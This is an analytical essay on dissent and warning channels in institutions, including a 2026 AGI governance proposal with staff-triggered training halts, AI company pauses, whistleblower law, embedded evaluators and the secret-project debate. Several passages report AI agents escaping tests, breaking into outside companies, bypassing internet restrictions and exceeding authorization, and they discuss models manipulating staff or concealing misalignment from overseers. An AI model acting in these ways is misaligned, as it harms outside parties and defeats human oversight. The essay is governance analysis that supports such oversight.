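A language model can argue against a group without the risk to career or friendships that a human dissenter might face. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 350 people in 120 online groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a separate AI system that was often wrong. In some groups a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, challenged that advice, and in others it challenged the majority's initial opinion. It either asked a few questions at the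 start or took part throughout.

Only one of the four versions, the model that challenged the AI advice throughout the discussion, significantly improved accuracy compared with having no critic. The improvement was small and only just statistically significant. The versions that challenged the majority, as a devil's advocate normally does, had no significant effect. People in the most accurate condition also rated their own performance lowest. A program that judged its critics by how satisfied people felt after meetings might remove the useful ones.

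Those groups had no hierarchy. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", who was assigned a different preference from the seniors. In one condition, a language model raised its own counterarguments. In another, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own.

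Juniors felt more satisfied and less marginalized when the model made its own counterarguments. Having the model relay the juniors' messages had the opposite effect, and their average rating of psychological safety was 3.17, compared with 4.25 without the AI. Many juniors watched the seniors ignore their argument. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. A follow-up paper, *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), explains that relaying a message through the AI hid who had written it but made it count for less.

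Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, which suggests that a model can make dissent more comfortable without making it more influential. The tasks, choosing a team leader and a contractor, had no correct answer, so this result does not show that the seniors were wrong.

Language models may be more useful for running a discussion than for opposing it. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 26 of 46 groups (57%) reached the correct decision with a model as facilitator, compared with 15 of 46 (33%) without one. A second version of the facilitator produced the same score. This was an experiment, and nobody has shown that the benefit carries over to safety decisions made on a deadline by people whose careers are at stake.

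### Rival teams

Kennedy's advisers developed rival plans during the Cuban missile crisis, and intelligence agencies have used rival teams more formally. The best-known case also shows why their members must be chosen carefully. Some of the President's intelligence advisers believed the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, and in 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, let outside experts examine the secret evidence on Soviet forces and write their own assessment. The most influential of the outside panels, usually called Team B, examined Soviet strategic aims under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia.

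Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. It also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that American intelligence had missed, which meant that a lack of evidence could never count against the threat.

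Pipes criticized CIA analysts, with some reason, for tending to assume that Soviet leaders reasoned as Americans did. But the organizers of the rival team had deliberately chosen people who already took a darker view of Soviet intentions, so their agreement with one another was weak evidence. The team also argued for higher estimates when the CIA's were already too high. An internal review in 1989 found that for more than a decade the agency had overestimated how quickly the Soviets would modernize their long-range nuclear forces.

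Israel made a rival team permanent after Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on it on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. In the week before the attack, a junior intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that Egypt's military exercise might be a cover for war. His superior left the warning out of the command's reports.

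After the war, military intelligence set up a small review department to argue against its prevailing assessments, so dissent does not have to depend on a junior officer risking a quarrel. The department is nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely". Its officers can choose their own subjects and report to the head of military intelligence, so a desk officer's superior cannot easily block their papers.

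The department still existed when Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. That July, according to The New York Times, a signals intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched an attack plan Israel had obtained, and a colonel dismissed her concerns. Having a standing critic evidently did not stop the organization from again settling on a false assumption. But one failure in fifty years does not prove that the department is useless, because wars prevented by good warnings are hard to count.

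### Filing an objection at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has one of the most developed dissent channels. Under its Differing Professional Opinion process, an employee files a written objection to an agency position. A three-person panel examines the objection, and the employee can propose candidates for one seat. A senior official then decides based on the panel's advice, and the employee can appeal the decision.

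Michael Peck had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. The plant's licence required it to withstand an earthquake of a specified strength and still shut down safely. In 2008 researchers identified a new fault just offshore. Peck argued that, according to later studies, this fault and two others nearby could shake the plant harder than the earthquake specified in the licence. The NRC held that the owner had already shown the plant could survive a larger earthquake on another fault. Peck replied that this earlier analysis had used less demanding assumptions and could not substitute for the licence requirement. He wanted the plant to stop operating until its owner showed that it met the requirement.

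An earlier formal objection had not changed the NRC's position, so Peck filed a Differing Professional Opinion in July 2013. A panel reviewed it and found no immediate or significant safety concern. In May 2014 the head of the NRC's reactor office decided against him, and in June Peck appealed to the agency's most senior staff official. The Associated Press obtained the objection and reported on it in August. The official rejected the appeal in September, and the NRC then published the file.

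The process did much of what a dissent channel should do. Peck's objection reached people who could act on it, and he received a written technical answer. His losing does not mean the process failed. But everyone who judged the objection worked for the agency whose position he was disputing, and the head of the office responsible for that position made the first decision. The process also took fourteen months, and the plant kept running throughout. Keeping it running was reasonable if the panel was right, but a process that slow would be useless against a danger that might arrive within days.

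### Two other ways to carry an objection

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, after many of its staff objected to the war in Vietnam and Cambodia. Diplomats can use it to send a message to the department's policy planning staff, who pass it to senior officials and are supposed to send a substantive reply, normally within 60 working days. The procedure does not include an investigation by a panel or a right of appeal.

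On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the American embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops finished leaving on 31 August. The message quickly reached the Secretary of State, who read it and replied, but Kabul fell on 15 August, earlier than even the dissenters had expected.

Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes *reporting* mechanisms such as this one, which make leaders aware of dissent, from *resolution* mechanisms, which try to settle the disagreement. Agencies tend to use resolution mechanisms for technical disputes. This makes sense because a panel can check a calculation about an earthquake but has no comparable way to settle whether a war is wise.

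After the Columbia accident, NASA set up *technical authorities*, who are senior engineers, safety officials and medical officers who do not depend on a program for their funding. Program managers need their agreement to waive certain technical requirements, so a technical authority can object without filing a complaint. Unresolved disagreements go up the hierarchy, if necessary to the head of the agency.

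In June 2006, as NASA prepared to launch the shuttle Discovery, its chief engineer and chief safety officer recorded their objections to flying because they worried that foam might break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch because he reasoned that damage during launch would threaten the shuttle more than the crew, who could shelter in the space station until a rescue. The two officials accepted his decision for that reason and did not appeal. Discovery returned safely.

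One safe flight cannot show that Griffin was right. But the person responsible knew who objected and why, and had to give a reason for overruling them, which was a large change from the Challenger launch twenty years earlier.

### Stopping first and arguing later

At Toyota's factories, any worker on the production line who suspects a fault can pull a cord. A team leader then checks the problem, and the line stops unless the leader can fix it in time. Construction and manufacturing firms often have stop-work programs that let employees refuse dangerous tasks. American law gives narrower protection. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule protecting workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that this right lets workers stop doing their own jobs but does not let them halt a whole project.

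Stop-work authority is useful only if someone recognizes the danger. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it in April 2010, but the crew explained away an abnormal pressure test and carried on, and the well blew out, killing 11 people. The cords that factory workers pull to stop a production line work partly because stops are routine and usually short. When stopping means losing millions of dollars or falling behind a competitor, an employee who has the authority may not dare to use it.

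### Critics who are heard and ignored

James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, described a subtler failure in a 1968 article in *The Atlantic*, "How Could Vietnam Happen?" George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, opposed escalating the war. His colleagues came to treat him as their devil's advocate and regularly invited him to make his case. The war continued, but Thomson thought this routine let Ball feel that he had done his duty and his colleagues feel that they had considered the alternative.

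On 21 July 1965 Johnson gave Ball a long hearing on whether to cut American losses in Vietnam. A week later he announced that he was raising troop levels there from 75,000 to 125,000. Johnson may have seriously considered Ball's argument and rejected it, so the outcome alone does not prove that the hearing was token. But calling Ball a devil's advocate when he sincerely opposed the war gave the others a way to discount him. In the experiment by Nemeth and colleagues, too, people who argued their real opinion as an assigned role had less effect than a sincere dissenter.

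A program could make token hearings easier to detect by having decision-makers write down beforehand what evidence would change their minds. It could also report, at least to its overseers, how often an objection changed a decision and how long it took to answer one. A dissent channel that never changes a decision over many years is probably a formality, although a low rate could mean that most objections were mistaken.

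Retaliation can make even a good dissent procedure useless. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, forwarded a message in which his staff condemned American silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh, one of the first uses of the Dissent Channel. Nixon and Kissinger kept their policy, and Blood lost his post. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using such channels, although most agencies forbid retaliation. She also cites the Office of Special Counsel's view that it is "untested" whether whistleblower laws protect people who use the channels.

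### A design for a centralized AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse combines versions of several of these procedures in her proposals for a government AGI project. Her dissent channel follows the NRC's. A panel, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, would review the complaint, and the complainant could appeal. She suggests drawing the panel from the project's internal audit team, which would check whether people followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. The channel would be open to contractors as well as government employees, since many of the staff would probably come from AI companies.

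Surrogates would keep complainants anonymous, and the panel is less likely to ignore a human expert who openly speaks for a colleague than the AI relay that Lee and colleagues tested. But the panel could not question the complainant directly, and in a compartmentalized project the content of an objection might reveal who could have written it.

If a danger were urgent, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated senior employee, who would carry out the order. Senior employees would take turns in this role and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, whoever asked for the halt would have to justify it in a report to the compliance and risk teams. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would have the final say on whether to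 resume. The President could also order a halt.

False alarms would waste little time if the first stop were short. If 200 employees each stopped a run by mistake once every five years, there would be 40 mistaken stops a year. At one hour each, these would take up less than 0.5% of the year, though restarting a large run could add to the lost time. Because sabotage is a more serious worry, Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version, in which employees could only request a pause and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. She notes that this might be too slow if a model could escape human control within minutes or hours, a possibility she calls speculative but not thoroughly rebutted.

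The board would vote on the project's safety case before and after the main phase of training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model received new access to data, computers or other systems. Each approval would need a supermajority. On a board of five with a two-thirds rule, for example, two doubters could stop the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategy to others. She admits that the two are hard to separate, since fear of a rival could affect how much risk the members accept.

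Choosing the board would raise the same problem as choosing Team B. Hastings-Woodhouse wants members who specifically understand catastrophic risks from AI, and she cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in the field. But the survey also found that familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how worried people were. A president who chose members for their expertise might therefore also be choosing the most worried people, and one who wanted a compliant board could use that as an excuse to appoint people who knew little. Including informed sceptics would make the board harder to dismiss.

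A separate risk team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint but would not help decide whether to proceed. In 1983 the National Research Council recommended that federal agencies clearly distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. It did not recommend separate staffs for the two jobs, because the staffs might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separate teams that meet often, perhaps weekly.

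The table compares her main proposals with their nearest precedents. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Proposal | Nearest precedent | How well the precedent has tested it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dissent channel with a panel and appeal | NRC's Differing Professional Opinions | Partly: long use on technical disputes, but slow and internal |
| Surrogates for complainants | Existing government dissent channels | Weakly: in use, but with little evidence that they remove fear |
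| Staff power to halt training | Toyota's cord and stop-work programs | Partly: long use, mostly for local faults and short stops |
| Board with binding authority | NRC's commissioners | Partly: they can refuse a reactor licence, but they regulate from outside |
| Separate team to estimate catastrophic risk | Risk assessment of chemicals and reactors | Weakly: no established method exists for advanced AI |

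She also cites the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities, as a precedent for the board. It is a closer match because it reviews secret government work and its members must be experts in nuclear safety. But the department only has to give the safety board access and respond to its recommendations, which it may reject. SUBSAFE is a better precedent for a binding technical refusal inside a secret program, although its engineers apply standards that the Navy already understands.

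Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so she expects that a project following her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps until the missing research was done. A government project could apply one set of limits without worrying that a domestic competitor would ignore them, but it would still face pressure from a foreign rival. Factory cords that stop a line for a few minutes are weak evidence about whether a board could keep such a project stopped for a year.

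## How AI developers have handled internal warnings

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some of their most advanced work for weeks because of how their models had behaved. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers who had been publicly critical, for reasons that are still disputed. Warnings have more ways to get out of these companies than they would from a single, closed national AGI project, because the companies compete with each other, their staff can leave for a rival, and reporters see part of what they do.

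### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company backed down after press coverage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company had removed the clauses, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

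William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, received one of these agreements when he resigned. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he points out that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether a model is safe to release, and then used their equity to stop them from telling the public or the government. He also says the company kept the terms secret from current employees. If so, the agreements probably did little to silence current employees, but they put pressure on former employees, who otherwise had the least to fear from speaking.

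In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover many of the risks they feared because those risks were not yet illegal. They asked companies to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with their boards, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

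Saunders also describes a successful objection. In 2023 OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous they could be. The first draft defined a "Critical" level, for risks such as a new pathogen that could kill millions, but did not say whether OpenAI would release a model that reached it. A senior executive asked whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to do so until the company had reduced the risk, and OpenAI adopted one. However, the chief executive could still overrule the advisory group, and by the time Saunders wrote about this, many or all of the people who had spoken up had left.

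### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law written for this problem. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and from retaliating against those who do, even if no law has been broken. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors every quarter.

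These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who notices something odd may have to rely on general employment law. They also cover only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the authority to act. They do not cover reports to newspapers or to a nonprofit that tests models for the company.

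New York's general whistleblower law is broader in some respects. It protects employees in any industry, as well as former employees and some contractors, if they report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to the public. But they usually have to try to tell their employer before going to a public body.

Congress has not passed an equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The protection would apply to reports of security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. The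 last category would include many of the risks the 2024 letter was about.

Twenty-two advocacy groups support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the House version had not had a markup, in which a committee amends and votes on a bill. Both versions will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

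### Work that stopped in 2026

The victim of the year's best-known incident was the first to disclose it. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that someone had broken into its systems, but it did not know who. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI announced on 21 July that one of its own agents had escaped from a test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during tests it had believed were sealed off from the internet. The earliest of these tests dated from April, so for some of that time nobody had recognized what was happening.

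OpenAI also reported, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed failures that its existing pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring. If that account is complete, the warning passed all four steps without outside help. However, OpenAI is the only source, and it does not say whether anyone had wanted to stop sooner.

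Longer pauses followed. In August OpenAI said it had halted some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI paused other training and use of its most capable models wherever they could use external tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorization in internal tests.

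The companies made these expensive decisions while competing with each other, which is good evidence that they do not always give in to mission pressure. The shelved release is the strongest evidence, because the company acted on its own tests before the public had the model. Most of the pauses came after a model had reached systems that were off limits, and the companies themselves decided when it was safe to resume.

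Public examples probably make AI companies look better at handling internal warnings than they are. A long pause is hard to hide and earns the company some credit, while a manager who overrules a worried engineer has no reason to announce it. If companies acted on half of the serious warnings they received, for example, and outsiders heard about 80% of those but only 10% of the rest, successes would make up 89% of the cases known outside the companies. The bias can also run the other way, since a company that quickly fixes a fault may never mention it.

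A company can also be slow to warn the people it has put at risk. OpenAI was late to notify Australia about an incident involving the country's Medicare portal. Such a delay is a failure of the third step even if the staff who found the problem reported it at once.

### Going public

In July, staff from several AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all employees at the leading laboratories.

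The petition is weak evidence that internal channels had failed, because its signers wanted the whole industry to slow down, which no single employer could have granted. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that a researcher at Anthropic went further and resigned, warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the heads of several competitors agreed with him. At least on this question, many staff and their leaders were publicly asking for similar things.

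OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, around the beginning of October. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that managers told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

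OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. Its research leaders said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their public letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders declined to give details, saying they generally keep employment matters private.

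Outsiders cannot tell who is right. All three had criticized OpenAI or the industry in public, which gives the company a possible motive. But Korbak had written that he was glad to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, so the company had tolerated at least some criticism. Even if there was a real breach of confidentiality, managers might have forgiven it in a less troublesome employee.

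The dismissals may deter colleagues from raising concerns, whatever the reasons for them, since employees often learn the risks of speaking up from stories about others. The three researchers said this was already happening, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), though nobody has measured the effect. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar dispute from January, when OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated, and she disputes its explanation.

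### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei also proposed *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that these pledges are voluntary, like the September accord with the White House.

Anthropic acted first, and by 15 October it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what reviewers could publish.

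OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares the terms with the most available detail.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own findings, with narrow redactions that it can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
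| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that OpenAI's arrangements with evaluators fall well short of employee-level access. The pilots last only six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but its first assignment is to look for misbehaviour in one large training run. OpenAI says it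 is trying to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that norms for such work do not exist yet. The three dismissed researchers see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

An embedded evaluator could also give a worried employee someone to talk to outside her chain of command. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule protects the company from gossip, but nobody can independently establish a doubt that exists only in an engineer's head. OpenAI engineers may also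 be reluctant to talk because of what happened to Korbak.

None of these reviewers is fully independent, because the companies choose them and decide what they see. Some also have financial ties to the companies they review. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it.

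### Siloed projects and unreleased models

AI companies have begun to compartmentalize information for much the same reason General Groves did. Amodei said in a 2023 interview that Anthropic limited how many of its staff knew about its most valuable training techniques. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put some projects inside "tents". During the development of its o1 model, staff working on it had to check that a colleague was also in the tent before discussing it in shared office space. There is no public evidence that a tent has kept a safety researcher from noticing a danger, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it if one had.

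Evidence on how long companies use their models before releasing them is also incomplete. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, but companies do not routinely publish such dates, and a shelved model may stay in internal use indefinitely. The interval matters because many safety rules apply at release, but the agent that broke into Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased OpenAI prototype. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public has no right to see the summaries.

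A law can easily fail to cover this period, as the AI Kill Switch Act shows. Two members of the House introduced the bill two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in. It would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and would let the department order a shutdown. But it covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it.

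## Would a sole AGI project misjudge safety? The argument premise by premise

A sole AGI project would have no domestic competitor, and its critics fear that it would misjudge whether its own systems were safe. Their argument has four premises:

1. A sole project would be secret and compartmentalized.
2. Secrecy and compartmentalization make warnings fail more often.
3. No outside body could catch a mistake in time.
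4. Safety calls about AGI rest on ambiguous evidence, and a wrong one may be irreversible.

Someone who thought each of the four premises 80% likely, and independent of the others, would think it only 41% likely that all four were true. Today's companies are secretive too, so even if all four are true, an argument against a sole project has to show that it would do worse than those companies, not just that it would fall short of an ideal.

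### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, made much of this argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025). He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. He also expected AI systems to do much of the research, so few people would need to know about it.

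A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was aligned, meaning it had the goals and limits its developers intended. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss as implausible and which solutions had too many drawbacks. For example, they might have to choose whether to retrain the system so that staff could monitor its thinking, which would take time and make the system weaker. The President would lack the expertise to evaluate a safety case, and he would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might leak.

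Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is aligned. He argues that some alignment failures would lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once a system was more capable than its overseers and had broad access, one such failure could be catastrophic. His guesses at the probability of each kind of outcome are little help because they add up to 95% and include two categories missing from his list.

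He used to think that openness would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race as hard as they can anyway, and that China will find out what American companies are doing, much as Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb while Congress was kept in the dark. His proposal is to publish what the systems can do and why their developers think they are safe, while guarding the *weights*, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy of a model. In practice this would mean that:

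- a company whose models reached agreed benchmark scores would post its best internal results publicly;
- at least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use;
- the company would publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments;
- employees could criticize the safety case in public without asking permission.

He expects this to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to work on the safety case. He acknowledges that the same small group would still make the decisions, and he is not confident in his specific recommendations.

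The proposal may be riskier than he acknowledges. China might learn little that its spies didn't already know, but smaller states and terrorist groups, which have fewer spies, might learn more. News that something is possible can also help a competitor. Publishing a safety case seems less risky than publishing capabilities, since most of the safety case would be about how the developer tests and restrains a model.

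Kokotajlo objects mainly to secrecy, and he does not assume there is only one project. The secret project he describes is a company with competitors and White House support, so his argument applies to several secretive companies almost as well as to a single government project.

### The case for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in "IV. The Project", from his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He imagined a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site, perhaps under contracts like the Pentagon's with Boeing. He did not want company executives to have sole command of something so powerful. He argued that the AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", while courts, laws and the military's own norms have restrained the US government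 for centuries.

The government's record is less reassuring for nuclear weapons. As Gibbons points out, the President alone can order a launch, and most Americans say in polls that they are uncomfortable with this. She sees a similar danger in letting individual chief executives decide when to release powerful models.

Aschenbrenner's argument about safety is stronger. Competition could push companies to rush, and at least some might neglect safety. A country that was ahead might want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, but competing companies would all have to agree to do so. If spies stole a company's weights, that company's caution would no longer protect anyone. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent.

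A single project could also apply a single threshold for pausing. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will go ahead. A sole project could be four times as likely as each company to make the mistake and still be no more dangerous overall. But if all five use the same tests and would all make the same mistake, the chance is 10%, and the sole project loses this advantage. The calculation also assumes that one company's mistake is enough to cause a disaster that the others can't contain.

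In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could slow competing companies too, and teams inside one project could still race each other. Competition can also improve safety, since companies have reasons to scrutinize one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

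The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining the companies' computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause. But China might respond by centralizing its own work, and bureaucracy might slow the Americans down. Hadshar and Davidson also point out that if the government justified the project as a way to beat China, its leaders might find pausing politically harder, even with a longer lead. American officials already talk this way. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

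Hadshar and Davidson find it "very unclear" whether centralizing AGI development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. Someone who worries only about mistaken safety calls therefore has less reason to share that guess.

### Would a sole project be secret?

A sole AGI project would probably be secretive and insulated. Even Aschenbrenner, who wants such a project, expects "extreme vetting", constant monitoring, work in rooms built for handling secrets and less freedom to leave. American officials have also become less open about AI testing. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) revealed that the government's small AI testing centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House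 office.

A sole AGI project would probably be secret by default, but its founders could choose to disclose much of its safety work. The Large Hadron Collider is the only machine of its kind, and its safety assessments are public. An AGI project would need to protect its weights and most valuable methods from foreign spies, but that would not justify hiding its test results from independent experts. It would also have no domestic competitors to keep commercial secrets from, so researchers who had worked for different companies could compare what they had seen.

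### Would warnings fail more often?

The Navy's reactor program is secret and has an excellent safety record, while Challenger's engineers argued unsuccessfully against launching in an unclassified program. Warnings can therefore fail without secrecy, and secrecy alone doesn't make them fail. Nobody has measured how often warnings fail in comparable secret and open programs.

The evidence is stronger for some harms of secrecy than for others. The hidden-profile experiments clearly found that groups are worse at combining facts when those facts are divided among their members. The claim that secrecy makes people more afraid is mostly inferred from the penalties and from individual cases. A new AGI project could copy the Navy's practice of giving independent engineers the power to refuse, but at first it would lack other advantages that Naval Reactors had, especially a stable technology and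 years of feedback about what goes wrong.

Consolidation would also make it harder for engineers to leave over a disagreement. An engineer who loses an argument at one AI company can now take her skills to another, and her employer knows it. At a sole project, resigning would mean giving up frontier AI work in her own country. That would discourage her from speaking up and give managers less reason to keep her happy.

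### Could outsiders catch a mistake in time?

Governments can clear outsiders to review the safety of a secret program when they want to, so the claim that no outside body could do this is too strong. Sidney Drell's panel reviewed secret nuclear weapons and found serious safety problems, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board routinely inspects secret weapons plants.

Slow review is a bigger difficulty. Drell's panel reported sixteen years after Sandia's formal warning, and the nuclear regulator took fourteen months to settle Michael Peck's objection about earthquakes. An AGI project might have to decide within days whether to continue a training run, so its reviewers would need to be inside the project already, with access to the models.

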